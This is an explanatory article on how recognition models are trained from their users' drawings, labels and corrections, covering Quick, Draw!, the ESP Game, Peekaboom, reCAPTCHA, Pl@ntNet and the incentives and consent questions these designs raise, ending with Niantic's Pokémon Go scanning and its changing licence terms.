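# Training a recognition model on its users' own drawings and labels

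## How players' drawings reach the model

A recognition model is a trained program that assigns an input, such as a drawing, a photo or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of categories. It learns from examples labeled with the right answer, and it usually needs many of them. Paying people to produce these examples is slow and expensive, so some operators get them from their own users instead. The plant app Pl@ntNet proposes a species for a photo and lets users confirm or correct it. The Google game Quick, Draw! gives players a word to draw and keeps both the drawing and the word. A contributor is anyone whose play, upload, vote or correction may become training data this way.

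Quick, Draw! is a good starting point because Google has published its rules, the format of its stored records and about 50 million of its drawings. Google has said much less about what the live game does with the drawings, and a fair amount of what people believe about this is guesswork.

### One round

The game runs in a web browser. It shows the player a prompt word, such as "bicycle", and Google asks for the drawing "in under 20 seconds". The player draws with a mouse or a finger while the game calls out guesses from a neural network (a program whose output depends on very many adjustable numbers). Quartz quoted one series of guesses as "I see bread…pool…purse…". The round stops when a guess matches the prompt word or the time runs out. A game has six rounds with randomly chosen words, and the player earns a point for each drawing that the network recognises in time, according to Deselaers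 and Walker's *Introducing the Kaggle “Quick, Draw!” Doodle Recognition Challenge* (2018). At the end, the player sees which drawings the network recognised and what else it guessed they were.

Most successful rounds end well before the time limit. The recognised drawings studied in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) had a median drawing time of 9.6 seconds. The network often identifies the word while the player is still drawing, so many of the drawings Google keeps are unfinished.

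The model's guesses depend on how the player draws as well as on the finished drawing. MIT Technology Review's *Want to Understand AI?* (2016) described a system that analyses the strokes along with the shape. Strokes carry information that a finished picture loses, such as the direction in which a circle was drawn. Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018) cites a count in which 86% of American players drew their circles counterclockwise and 80% of Japanese players drew them clockwise, though the Japanese sample was only 800 drawings, against 50,000 American ones.

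### The stored record

Each drawing in the public data comes with five other pieces of information. Google's *The Quick, Draw! Dataset* documents the format and gives a sample, a nose:

| Field | What it holds | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| key_id | a number unique to the drawing | 5891796615823360 |
| word | the prompt word | nose |
| countrycode | where the player was | AE (United Arab Emirates) |
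| timestamp | when the player made the drawing | 1 March 2017, 20:41:36 UTC |
| recognized | whether the game's network guessed the word | true |
| drawing | the strokes, point by point | horizontal positions starting 129, 128, 129, 129, 130 |

Every stroke consists of three parallel lists: horizontal positions, vertical positions, and the time of each point in milliseconds since the first one. Anyone with the raw file can replay the drawing as the player made it.

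The prompt word, such as "nose", serves as the drawing's label, meaning the category that training treats as the right answer. The game chooses the word before the player draws, so nobody has to look at the drawing to label it. This makes labelled drawings easy to collect, but it also means some labels are wrong, as when players asked to draw a seesaw drew a saw.

The "recognized" field records only whether the game's own network guessed the prompt word in time. It is easy to mistake for a human rating of the drawing's quality, but even a good drawing can be marked as unrecognized.

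The public files have no field for the player and nothing else that links two drawings by the same person. Researchers using them therefore cannot tell a careful contributor from a vandal by looking at the player's other drawings, or collect everything one person drew. Google's internal logs may well contain more information. Pera and colleagues, who got a far larger set from Google under a non-disclosure agreement, write that the country recorded for a drawing comes from the player's IP address.

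Google also offers smaller versions of the same drawings that leave out some of the data. The simplified files drop the timing, scale every drawing to fit a 256-by-256 grid and thin out the points with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which discards points that lie close to a straight line between the points it keeps. Another version turns each drawing into a 28-by-28-pixel grey image, which also loses the order of the strokes. In the copy of the collection on Hugging Face's *Quick, Draw!* page, the raw data take up about 135 gigabytes and the simplified data under 10. A team that uses the smaller files therefore lacks some of the information that the game's own network used.

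### From a drawing to a better guess

An input together with its label is a training example. During training, the network takes in a drawing and puts out a probability for each category, of which Quick, Draw! has 345. The training program then compares this output with the label and computes a penalty, the loss. A common choice is

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{label}},$$

where $p_{\text{label}}$ is the probability that the network gave to the labelled category. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 345 categories has a loss of about 5.8 on the nose. If it gives "nose" 20%, the loss is 1.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. The program shifts each of the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to other examples, and repeats this a great many times. The formula has no term for whether the label is true. A saw with the label "see saw" pushes the network towards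 calling saws seesaws. If the network already recognises saws well, this wrong label even pushes it harder than a correct one would, because the lower the probability it gave to the labelled category, the bigger the correction.

Deployment means making the trained network available to users. The numbers it learned in training ordinarily stay fixed after that, so a player who draws fifty ducks in a row does not change how the network interprets the next one. The network improves only if someone retrains it, which means updating it on data gathered since its last training and replacing the old version with the new one. An operator can do this every few years or every night.

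The whole cycle, for any recognition model that learns from its users, runs as follows:

1. People use the current version. In Quick, Draw! they draw while the network guesses.
2. The operator stores their inputs, with whatever else it chooses to log.
3. Each input gets a label. The game takes the prompt word; other systems take a user's correction or combine several people's votes.
4. The operator selects which examples to train on, and throws out or sets aside the rest.
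5. The operator trains a new version on the selected examples, either from scratch or starting from the old version's numbers.
6. The operator tests the new version on a test set, that is, on labelled examples kept out of training and used only to measure a model.
7. If the results are good enough, the operator releases the new version, and people start using it.

Each new version of the model determines when a round of Quick, Draw! stops and which drawings get the recognised flag, so it affects the data that may train the next version.

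Selecting examples gets the least attention of these steps but can change the data the most. Researchers have drawn very different collections from the same pool of Quick, Draw! drawings. For one early project, Google picked 75,000 drawings at random from each category, including scribbles. Pera and colleagues had only recognised drawings. For *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) wanted to train a small model to draw well from a typed phrase, so he kept the best 0.5% of the 50 million drawings, or roughly 250,000. To find them, he had a vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text) rate 12,704 drawings from his various sources, fitted a simple scoring rule to those ratings, and used the rule to score everything else. This selection suits a model meant to produce neat drawings, but it would probably suit a recognition model badly, since that model has to cope with whatever a hurried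 player draws.

### Scale, and what became of the drawings

Quick, Draw! went online in mid-November 2016 as one of a batch of Google "A.I. Experiments". Jongmin Kim, one of its makers, posting as cmiscm, announced the launch on November 15 in *Quick, Draw!* (2016) and recalled working on it earlier that year as a "20% project", a side project that Google lets employees do during working hours. Google also credits Jonas Jongejan, Henry Rowley, Takashi Kawashima, Nick Fox-Gieg, and colleagues at its Creative Lab and Data Arts Team.

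Google's award entry to the advertising festival Cannes Lions (2017) reported 92 million games and 500 million drawings. By August of that year, Jana and Lovejoy (2017) put the total at 800 million drawings, from twenty million people in 100 nations, in *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*. Google later published *A look at one billion drawings from around the world*, and by late 2018 it reported more than a billion. The set that Pera and colleagues analysed runs from November 2016 to December 2019 and holds 2.6 billion drawings from 236 countries and territories. It leaves out every drawing that the network failed to recognise, so players must have made more than that.

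Only a small part of this is public. Google released its collection in 2017 under a licence that lets anyone reuse the drawings with credit. Hugging Face's copy contains 50,426,266 drawings, less than 2% of the number in the 2026 study. Google says the drawings were individually moderated but warns that inappropriate content may remain. It does not explain how it picked these 50 million from the hundreds of millions it had, which makes it hard to use the public files to estimate, say, how often players fail.

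Several later systems learned from the drawings. The best known is sketch-rnn, which David Ha and Douglas Eck of Google presented in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017). It generates drawings instead of recognising them: given the start of a cat, it can suggest ways to continue. Ha and Eck divided each category's 75,000 drawings into 70,000 for training, 2,500 for validation (checking progress and making choices during training) and 2,500 for the final test. Quartz's *Google took your drawings and taught its AI to sketch* reported that more than 5 million drawings went into the model. Google has also said that the game's data is used in AutoDraw, a tool that offers to replace the user's rough drawing with a clean one by an artist. A Google technologist told Popular Science's *Google is using AI to help humans and computers communicate through art* that AutoDraw's network was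 originally meant to recognise handwriting.

### Whether the live game learns from its players

Google's record shows that players' drawings trained new models, which the company named. It is less clear whether the drawings also trained the network that does the guessing. Google invites players to help teach that network and tells them that "the more you play with it, the more it will learn". The Cannes entry made a safer claim, "the more it can learn". Reporters made the promise sound firmer. Two days after the launch, Scharping (2016), in *You Can Play Pictionary with Google's AI*, told readers that each session adds data to help the computer fine-tune its decisions. Lu, in *How Does Google "Quick, Draw!" Work?*, thought it "safe to assume" that the algorithms would get smarter as more people played. Ten years on, Pera and colleagues still describe a network that improves as drawings come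 in, but they don't measure the improvement, which is reasonable in a study of human concepts.

There is no public account of when or how often Google retrained the live network, which drawings it used, or how retraining affected the network's accuracy. Google has also not said what data it used to train the launch version, which cannot have included drawings by the game's public players because they had not yet played. The Cannes entry mentions only that Google "initially trained" the network on a few hundred concepts and used its Handwriting Recognition API, which gives other programs access to Google's handwriting recogniser.

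Jana and Lovejoy looked at more than 115,000 drawings of shoes, found that nearly all showed something like a sneaker, and reported that "the neural network" had consequently learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. Some network at Google had therefore trained on players' drawings by August 2017, though they do not say it was the one in the game. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed 1,150 Quick, Draw! users examples from the recogniser's training set to see whether this helped them understand its guesses. Those examples were probably earlier players' drawings, which the game's results screen also displays, and that would mean the recogniser had learned from players at least once. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show that the network steadily improves with play.

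Other details suggest that the network changed little. Google hoped to add concepts over time, which would have required further training, but the number of categories barely changed. The public collection has 345, the game had 345 in November 2018, and the drawings collected up to the end of 2019 cover 344. In September 2018, Deselaers and Walker invited outsiders to build a better classifier from the public data and asked how far they could improve on "our original production model". That phrase is weak evidence, because it could describe either a network unchanged since the launch or a first version that Google had long since replaced.

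An outsider could partly test this, because the public records include a timestamp and the recognised flag for each drawing. If Google switched to a better network, the share of recognised drawings should jump that day across many categories at once. A slow rise would be weaker evidence, because players also get better at the game, and a change in who was playing could have a similar effect. Google has not explained how it chose which drawings to publish, and that choice could also distort the shares. The larger set from the 2026 study doesn't help, because it contains only recognised drawings.

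## Designing a task that yields a label with every input

Quick, Draw! gets its labels by choosing the word before the player draws. An operator can also show a picture to two strangers and keep the word they both type. It can pair a question whose answer is known with one whose answer isn't, and trust people's answers to the unknown one if they get the known one right. Or it can have the model guess and ask the user to confirm or correct the guess.

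Few of these designs reward people for good training data, because the operator cannot quickly recognise it. Most reward something easier to observe, such as a match with a partner. Many of the typical errors arise because people do whatever earns the reward, even when it produces bad data.

### The label comes first

The operator picks a category and shows its name, the contributor makes a matching input, and the operator stores the input with the category as its label. This works for things people can produce on request, such as drawings, handwriting or spoken words. It can't label a photo that already exists.

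In Quick, Draw!, a crude drawing earns the same point as a careful one if the network recognises it. Pera and colleagues quote a message inviting players to add to "the world's largest doodling dataset". Neither the scoring nor the message gives a player much reason to finish a drawing that is going badly. Greydanus describes many of the 50 million drawings as abandoned or unrecognisable. He accepted a drawing for *PenGPT* only if the game had recognised it, its total line length and number of strokes fell within set ranges for its category, and a small classifier named the category with at least 50% confidence. The length rule alone discards the sparser half of every category. Length and stroke count are still poor measures of quality. They had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with a vision-language model's judgements, against 0.60 for his trained scoring rule, so an operator could not get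 better drawings just by rewarding players for more ink.

The network's guess is the game's immediate check on players who ignore the prompt word, but it misses some of them. Pera and colleagues report that some players wrote the word instead of drawing it. Their collection contains only drawings that the network recognised, so the network apparently accepted some of the written words.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, also gave people the label first, but their twelve volunteers spent 60 to 80 seconds on each drawing, using a pen and tablet, and no network interrupted them. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then wrote a caption for each drawing. If the caption lacked the category's name, the team discarded the drawing and a volunteer drew it again. This produced 23,100 drawings in 300 categories, or about 77 per category, compared with about 144,000 per category in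 Quick, Draw!. At 70 seconds each, the drawings took about 450 hours, or 37 hours per volunteer, not counting redrawing. The caption check also biases the dataset, since it removes any drawing that GPT-4o could not name, even one that a person would have understood.

### What stopping at the first correct guess does

Quick, Draw! ends the round at the first correct guess. This keeps the game fast and gives the player a clear moment of success, but it also makes the amount of drawing depend on how well the network recognizes sketches. If the network guesses "bicycle" from two wheels and a bar, the round ends before the player draws the handlebars. A better network would guess correctly sooner, so the stored drawings would get sparser even if players drew the same way as before.

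Ending a round at the first correct guess can leave the drawing unfinished. Unfinished drawings are good training data for the network in the live game, which has to guess from them, but they are much less useful for teaching a model to draw or for studying which parts of a bicycle people include. An operator who wants both kinds of data can let players finish and record the moment of the first correct guess, since a program could use the stored timings to cut a finished drawing back to any moment. Recognised drawings typically take about half of the 20 seconds, so if every player used the full time, the game would collect roughly half as many drawings per hour of drawing. It would probably also be less exciting.

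Players also learn what kinds of drawings the network recognizes. The results screen shows them examples of other people's drawings, so someone who has seen what the network recognizes as a camel can draw one like it next time. Quartz observed that players tend to draw the simplest and most traditional version of a thing, because the point is to help a computer guess it, and its reporter found few campfires seen from above. But this is one journalist's impression from browsing, and a 20-second limit would encourage simple drawings whoever was guessing.

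This may also have affected the main finding of Pera and colleagues, who grouped the drawings of each concept by visual similarity and found a median of two distinct forms, such as a slice of pizza and a whole one. The network probably recognised unusual but valid drawings of pizza less often, and the drawings it missed are not in the collection.

*Photo-Sketching* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a drawing game that scores quality instead of stopping at a guess. Before the player draws the outlines in a photo, a program finds them and scatters hidden reward points along them, with penalty points well away from them. A stroke that matches a reward point raises the score and a stroke too near a penalty point lowers it, so the player sees at once how the drawing is going. The game accepts the drawing only if the score reaches a set percentage of the available reward, which gives players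 a reason to continue until the main outlines are there.

Li and colleagues tested the score on drawings that paid workers had made earlier and that people had sorted by hand into 5,000 good and 1,947 bad. It caught 90% of the bad ones, and 96% of the bad ones among 100 new drawings collected through the game. They do not report how many good drawings it rejected, and a score that rejected everything would catch 100% of the bad ones, so an operator could not set the cut-off from these figures. The method also needs a reference to score against, such as a photo, and a duck drawn from memory has no single reference because there are countless acceptable ways to draw one. The team was still planning to release the game to the public, so its tests do not show how the method would fare with anonymous players who try to beat it.

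### Two strangers must agree

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, which labels pictures that already exist. The server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. Each types words without seeing the other's. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and move on, and the word becomes a label for the picture. A pair has two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures and earns a large bonus for finishing them all. They can skip a picture only if both press the pass button.

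The instructions tell players to "think like each other" and type the same thing, but never ask them to describe the picture. The picture is all that the two strangers have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type a word about it.

Partners who could talk to each other could agree on any word. The server therefore starts games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who log in together are unlikely to be paired, and it never pairs two players with the same IP address. Players could still collude on a larger scale, for example if a popular website told everyone to type "a". The operators would see pairs suddenly matching much faster, and could then pair people with recordings of earlier games, where the trick fails. They could also require several pairs to agree on a word before accepting it, although the version they launched required only one. Von Ahn and Dabbish argue that these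 measures make cheating unlikely to succeed, but they do not measure how many players tried.

Between August 9 and December 10, 2003, the game's 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one date, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. From this rate, von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock would need 31 days to put one label on each of the 425 million pictures then in Google's index.

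The labels were tested on 20 pictures picked at random from the first 1,023 that had gathered more than five labels. Fifteen people who had not played during the trial typed the six words they thought best described each picture. For every picture, the game's labels included the three words these people typed most often. Another 15 people looked at the first six labels that players had agreed on for each picture. On average, they said they would use 5.105 of the six (85%) to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and thought 0.105 (1.7%) had nothing to do with it. Searches for ten randomly chosen labels, including "car" and "smiling", returned only pictures that fitted the label.

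The sample of twenty pictures is small and probably favourable. A picture got a sixth label only if pairs kept agreeing about it, so confusing pictures had little chance of being included. The evidence is enough to conclude that the labels were mostly correct, but not that they were informative, because a game that collected only the most obvious words would also do well on these tests.

### Players choose obvious words

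Von Ahn and Dabbish expected players to start with general words such as "man" or "picture", so they added taboo words. Once a pair has agreed on a word for a picture, later pairs can see that word but may not type it. The game shows up to six taboo words per picture. Google licensed the idea and ran its own version, Google Image Labeler. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played the ESP Game and produced over 50 million labels, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013).

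Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played Google's version without looking at the pictures. It had only the taboo words to go on. For each word $t$ that it might type, given the set $T$ of taboo words, it estimated

$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t)\prod_{s \in T} P(s \mid t),$$

where $P(t)$ is how common the word is among all labels and $P(s \mid t)$ is how often the picture already had the label $s$ when players added $t$. The program then tried the likeliest words in turn. Given the taboo words "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and got a match with "truck".

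In 205 test games, the program matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 pictures that had at least one taboo word, which implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the rest. The taboo words stopped players from repeating a label, but they also contained most of the information the program needed to predict the next one.

The labels were repetitive. Of 496 pictures labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and colours made up more than 10% of all taboo words. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the game, because a player who recognises an oak gains nothing by typing "oak" if the partner is much more likely to type "tree". They also measured how surprising each label was, as $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that their model gave it. A label with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. The first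 label on a picture carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5. A single player's words became more informative over the round, from 8.7 bits for the first to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones. Players could think of better words, but a match on an obvious one often ended the round first, which is the same early stopping that occurs with strokes.

Jain and Parkes showed mathematically why players behave this way. In their model, a player first chooses how much effort to make, then the order in which to type the words that come to mind. Low effort brings up only common words, while high effort draws on the full range of words that fit the picture. If every match earns the same score and players want to match quickly, making low effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds for any distribution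 of word frequencies except a perfectly even one. If players instead care about matching on rare words, and speed does not matter (a strong assumption for a timed game), typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. High effort does too if word frequencies are like those of English and the difference in points between each word and the next rarer one is constant.

Google gave 50 to 150 points per match, with more for specific words. Robertson and colleagues found that these scores were only weakly related to how rare a word was. When they set their program to maximise points instead of matches, its first word was the same 95% of the time. They proposed awarding points in proportion to how surprising a word was, so that "red" would earn little on a picture already labelled "sunset" and "sky" but more on one labelled "face" and "nose". They also suggested delaying obvious words, so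 that "black" could produce a match only after, say, ten seconds. They did not test either idea on players.

Other researchers changed the game instead. *ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) describes KissKissBan, a 2009 game in which a third player has seven seconds to enter words that the other two may not use. Unlike taboo words, these words are hidden from the pair. In Harris's own game, both players see the same three to nine similar pictures. One gives clues to a chosen picture and the other picks it out. If the pictures are all sailboats, a clue like "boat" is useless. Clue-givers earn more for clues that few people have used, and guessers earn more for needing fewer guesses.

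Harris tested the labels by asking people to find the right picture among all 473 in the experiment. They succeeded 88.7% of the time with ClueMeIn's labels and 68.0% with labels from a copy of the ESP Game. ClueMeIn had also collected more than twice as many labels per picture, which may account for part of the difference. Harris also adjusted the game's incentives. He removed a countdown timer because some players deliberately slowed each other down. Giving both players the average of their scores made the game less enjoyable. He settled on separate scores plus a shared bonus of 25% of the pair's combined points, which was meant to discourage useless clues and careless guesses.

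Much of the ESP Game's original purpose is obsolete, because general-purpose models now describe ordinary pictures well. Agreement between people is still useful where an operator doubts the model. An operator training a recognition model can also avoid the obvious-word problem by having people choose from its fixed list of categories. Agreement is then weaker evidence, because two people choosing at random among five categories will match one time in five, while two people typing arbitrary words will almost never match. In Night Knights, a game for sorting pictures for research on light pollution, about 1,000 players classified about 40,000 pictures in a couple of months, according to *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025). The game's makers also developed an algorithm that estimates the right answer from many people's contributions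 as they arrive.

### Finding the object as well as naming it

Some models need data on where an object is in a picture. *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) describes a two-player game that collects this data, using labels from the ESP Game. One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word such as "cow", while the other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each of Boom's clicks uncovers a small circle of the picture, and Peek types guesses until one is right. Both players then get 50 points and swap roles. Boom can also "ping" an exact spot, to show for example that the word is "trunk" and not "elephant".

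In Peekaboom, as in Quick, Draw!, a correct guess ends the round and cuts the input short. This is useful because it shows how much of the picture a person needs to see to guess correctly. But it also rewards Boom for uncovering only the most recognizable parts, such as a dog's face and not its legs. To get an object's full extent, the researchers combined several rounds, kept the pixels that at least two players had uncovered, and drew a box around them.

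They compared these boxes with boxes that volunteers had drawn on 50 pictures. The overlap, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.754, and the lowest was 0.552. Three raters judged that all the pointers taken from pings were inside the right object. The test used only pictures with a single object to find, so it doesn't show how well the method works on pictures with several.

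Peekaboom borrowed the ESP Game's random pairing and IP checks and added seed images, whose answers the team had checked by hand. The server blacklisted players who consistently failed on these images and discarded their data. Peekaboom gave players 25 extra points for using hint buttons, which many games would penalise, because the hints recorded whether the word named an object, an action or some text in the picture.

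They also believed that ranks kept people playing. Of more than 15,000 account holders, 47% had scores within 5,000 points of the threshold for a new rank, although those scores were less than 2% of the possible range. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because most players in any game have low scores and the lowest threshold was 15,000 points. Still, 14,153 people completed over 1.1 million rounds in the first month.

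*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) describes a similar game, ClickMe-QuickDraw, with an AI model as the guesser. The player uncovers parts of a drawing and scores more the sooner the model recognises it. This rewards players for learning what the model responds to, which may differ from what a person needs to see. Players can skip drawings that do not match their label.

### A known answer vouches for an unknown one

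Seed images catch bad players over many rounds, but a website that tests each visitor only once needs a check that works immediately. Websites keep out automated programs by asking visitors to read distorted text, and *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) used these tests to transcribe old books and newspapers.

Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word isn't in the dictionary, the system shows it to a visitor along with a control word whose answer it already has, in random order. If the visitor types the control word correctly, they pass, and the system records their answer for the other word as a plausible guess.

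Each person's guess counts as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a spelling needs at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people who agree with each other and with one program are enough to settle a word. Three people who agree with each other but with neither program also settle it, and the word then becomes a control word for later visitors. About 68% of the words needed only two people. If six visitors ask for a different pair of words before the system has settled on a spelling, it discards the word as unreadable.

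A visitor's access to the website depends only on the control word, so anyone who could identify it could type nonsense for the other word. Control words are hard to identify because they, too, are words that both programs failed to read. The researchers calculated that a program guessing at random would have one chance in $10^{15}$ of getting a false control word accepted, because it would have to guess three different control words from a list of more than 100,000. That figure does not cover people who read the control word honestly but agree in advance on a joke answer for the other. The system relies on other users' votes to counter them.

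In 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of 24,080 words right, compared with 83.5% for a text-recognition program alone. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcriptions that the researchers used as the standard had originally contained 189. The system deciphered 440 million words in its first year. Google bought it in September 2009, according to EduTech Wiki's *reCaptcha* (2013).

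A known-answer check needs questions with one right answer. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) had students sort webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by how visible the mountain was. One of the researchers had already labelled about one picture in ten, and the students matched those labels only 49.1% of the time. Most of the students were not being careless, as the researcher's own labels were also inconsistent: 54% changed when the same researcher relabelled 232 of the pictures three months later. Merging the classes into "good" and "poor" raised the students' agreement to 90.2%. An operator who had excluded people for missing the exact class would have lost many good contributors, so the categories need to be coarse enough for careful people to agree on them.

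Bible and colleagues also tested whether a leaderboard and a shared progress display helped. In the closest comparison, between two remote sessions, the median student worked for 118 minutes with them and 95 without. The extra work may have had other causes, because the students were paid by the hour and not randomly assigned to sessions, and the session with the leaderboard was open for longer. Students worked at about the same speed with and without the game elements (397 and 415 labels an hour), and there is no sign that these elements improved the labels, which exactly matched the researcher's 50% and 51% of the time.

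### The model proposes and the user confirms or corrects

A user of an app like Pl@ntNet can accept the suggested species, enter another or leave. Users open the app to get an identification, so they have little reason to cheat. But people who ask what a plant is often cannot tell whether the answer is right, and accepting the suggestion takes the least effort.

Suppose the model is right about 900 of 1,000 photos, and users notice and correct 60 of its 100 mistakes. If the operator counts every uncorrected suggestion as a label, 96% of the labels are right. But all 40 wrong labels are mistakes the model already makes, and training on them will tend to make it more confident in those mistakes.

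reCAPTCHA avoided this problem because visitors never saw what the programs had read. When a person and a program gave the same answer, they had reached it separately, so the agreement was real evidence. A user who agrees with a suggestion already on the screen provides much weaker evidence. An operator can get some of that independence back by asking a small share of users for their own answer before showing them the model's. This adds work for people who came for a quick answer, and many will not know, so "I don't know" has to be one of the choices.

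Storing the model's suggestion alongside the user's response takes little work. The record should show whether the user confirmed the suggestion, corrected it or did nothing. Someone who closes the app may have been satisfied or may have given up, so doing nothing should not count as confirmation. Other people can check the uncertain cases, as Pl@ntNet's users do when they vote on each other's photos.

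### The designs side by side

| Design | Label source | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, Draw! | the prompt word | unfinished drawings; the word written out | the network's guess |
| CommonSketch, the collection in *SEA* | the category name given to a volunteer | loss of good drawings that GPT-4o cannot name | the caption has to contain the category name |
| Photo-Sketching game | the photo that the player draws from | missing or misplaced outlines | hidden reward and penalty points, with a cut-off score |
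| ESP Game | the word that two strangers both type | obvious or redundant words | random pairing, IP checks, recorded partners; taboo words against repetition |
| Peekaboom | the area uncovered before the partner guesses | only the most telling parts uncovered | seed images; several rounds combined |
| reCAPTCHA | votes from visitors and two text-recognition programs | a careless answer to the unknown word | the control word; at least 2.5 votes |
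| Mount Fuji labelling | usually one student's choice of class | confusion between neighbouring classes | reference labels on about one picture in ten |
| Confirm or correct, as in Pl@ntNet | the model's suggestion, unless the user changes it | the model's own mistakes accepted | other users' votes |

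## Asking contributors for permission

All of these designs collect data from people who came for something else, such as a game, the name of a plant or a way into a website. An operator that wants to train on this data has to tell them, and often has to ask their permission. To choose sensibly, contributors need to know before their first contribution what the operator will keep, what it will train, who else will get the data, and whether they can withdraw their data. If the operator later finds a new use for the data, it should ask again first.

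### The notice in Quick, Draw!

Google puts its notice on the game's opening page, where players see it before they draw. Google invites them to help teach the network and describes the collection of drawings as "shared publicly to help with machine learning research".

This makes it clear that anyone may get the drawings, but the notice is less clear on the other points. A player would expect Google to keep the picture, but probably not the timing of every point or the country the player was in. The notice gives research as the purpose, but Google also uses the drawings in AutoDraw, a tool for the general public. Few players would guess from "publicly" that Google would share a far larger set with some researchers in confidence.

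The notice does not mention withdrawal. Google could not pick out one person's drawings from the public files, because the files have no field for the player, and it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The notice could have included a sentence telling players that their drawings could not be withdrawn.

The page also doesn't offer a way to play without contributing. That is a small imposition when the contribution is a duck drawn in 20 seconds with no name attached, and it is hard to think of a use for the drawing that would upset the person who made it. Pokémon Go players contributed much more useful data.

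### Scanning in Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go is a 2016 phone game in which players walk to real places to catch virtual creatures. Many of its landmarks, called PokéStops, are objects such as statues and fountains. In *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning* (2020), the game's developer, Niantic, announced an optional feature for filming PokéStops. Players would walk around a landmark and upload videos of up to ten seconds each. Niantic would turn the videos into 3D maps to improve the game's augmented reality (AR), the display of virtual objects in the camera's view of the real world. It promised to blur faces and license plates automatically and not to tie the videos to player accounts.

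The feature opened to the most advanced players first, and by September 2020 to everyone at level 20 or above. Press accounts that date the scanning to 2021 put it slightly too late. According to Pokémon GO's instructions, players had to opt in on screen before their first scan, then chose whether to upload each video immediately or later.

Niantic rewarded scanning with in-game items, and enough scans of one PokéStop temporarily improved it. Gadget Hacks' *The Best Way to Avoid the New AR Mapping Tasks* described a mild backlash from players, who had to point their phones awkwardly at public places for rewards worth pennies.

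Niantic's privacy policy gave a similar purpose. The company would use the recordings to build a 3D understanding of real places, "with the goal of offering new types of AR experiences to our users". The same clause appears in the 2020 and 2021 versions, compared side by side in Diffchecker's *Niantic Privacy Policy changes 21/06/2021* (2021), and in Niantic's *Privacy Policy* (2023). The policy listed scanning among the uses that required consent, and players could switch the feature off at any time.

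In November 2024, Niantic described a much wider ambition in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024). The company said it already ran a Visual Positioning System, which works out where a phone is by comparing a picture from its camera with a map of the place. Players had scanned 10 million locations, and about a million new scans arrived each week, each with hundreds of images. Niantic had trained more than 50 million small neural networks on the scans, each covering one location or part of one.

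These networks can locate only views similar to those they have seen. If players filmed only the front of a church, the local network cannot locate someone standing behind it. The planned Large Geospatial Model would learn from thousands of churches what the back of one usually looks like. It outputs a position instead of a category, so it is not strictly a recognition model, but the question of permission is the same. Brachmann and Prisacariu named robotics and autonomous systems among the model's uses.

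After 404 Media reported on the post, Niantic added an editor's note saying that scanning was completely optional and that "merely walking around playing our games does not train an AI model". This contradicts accounts such as PetaPixel's *Pokémon GO Players Helped Build a 30 Billion AR Image Map* (2026), in which everyone who played supplied images. The number of people who scanned must be far smaller than the hundreds of millions who installed the game.

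Two days after the announcement, an open-source investigator and former British Army officer asked Brian McClendon, a senior Niantic executive, whether governments and militaries might buy such a model. "I could definitely see it," McClendon said, according to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’*. He thought a use was fine if any consumer might also have it, but that "adding amplitude to war" was a problem.

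### A new owner and new uses

In May 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for $3.5 billion. The mapping business kept the scans and became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, which started with $250 million and belongs mainly to Niantic's original investors. The games team took the name Scopely Explore in 2026 (Scopely, 2026). Someone who agreed to Niantic's terms in 2020 now plays a game run by Scopely, while Niantic Spatial holds the videos.

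Niantic changed the permission at the same time. In a new privacy policy, Niantic (2025) told players that their recordings would go straight to an unnamed "Third-Party Service", and that Niantic would not keep a copy. The recipient, presumably Niantic Spatial, would use them for a 3D understanding of places "and related technologies and services". Players could still switch scanning off, but only for the future. In 2016, Senator Al Franken had also asked Niantic for a list of the service providers that received user data. The company confirmed that it used such providers but did not specifically identify them, according to EPIC's *Pokemon GO Developer Niantic Responds to Sen. Franken Inquiry into Privacy Concerns* (2016).

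In its new terms of service, Niantic (2025) also treated scans differently from players' other uploads. For ordinary content, the licence covered running Niantic's own services. For scans, it was perpetual, Niantic could pass it on through several tiers of companies, and it extended to the "services, products and technologies of Niantic's sublicensees and transferees". Players had to guarantee that no such company's use of their scans would violate anyone's privacy, though they had no way of finding out what those uses would be.

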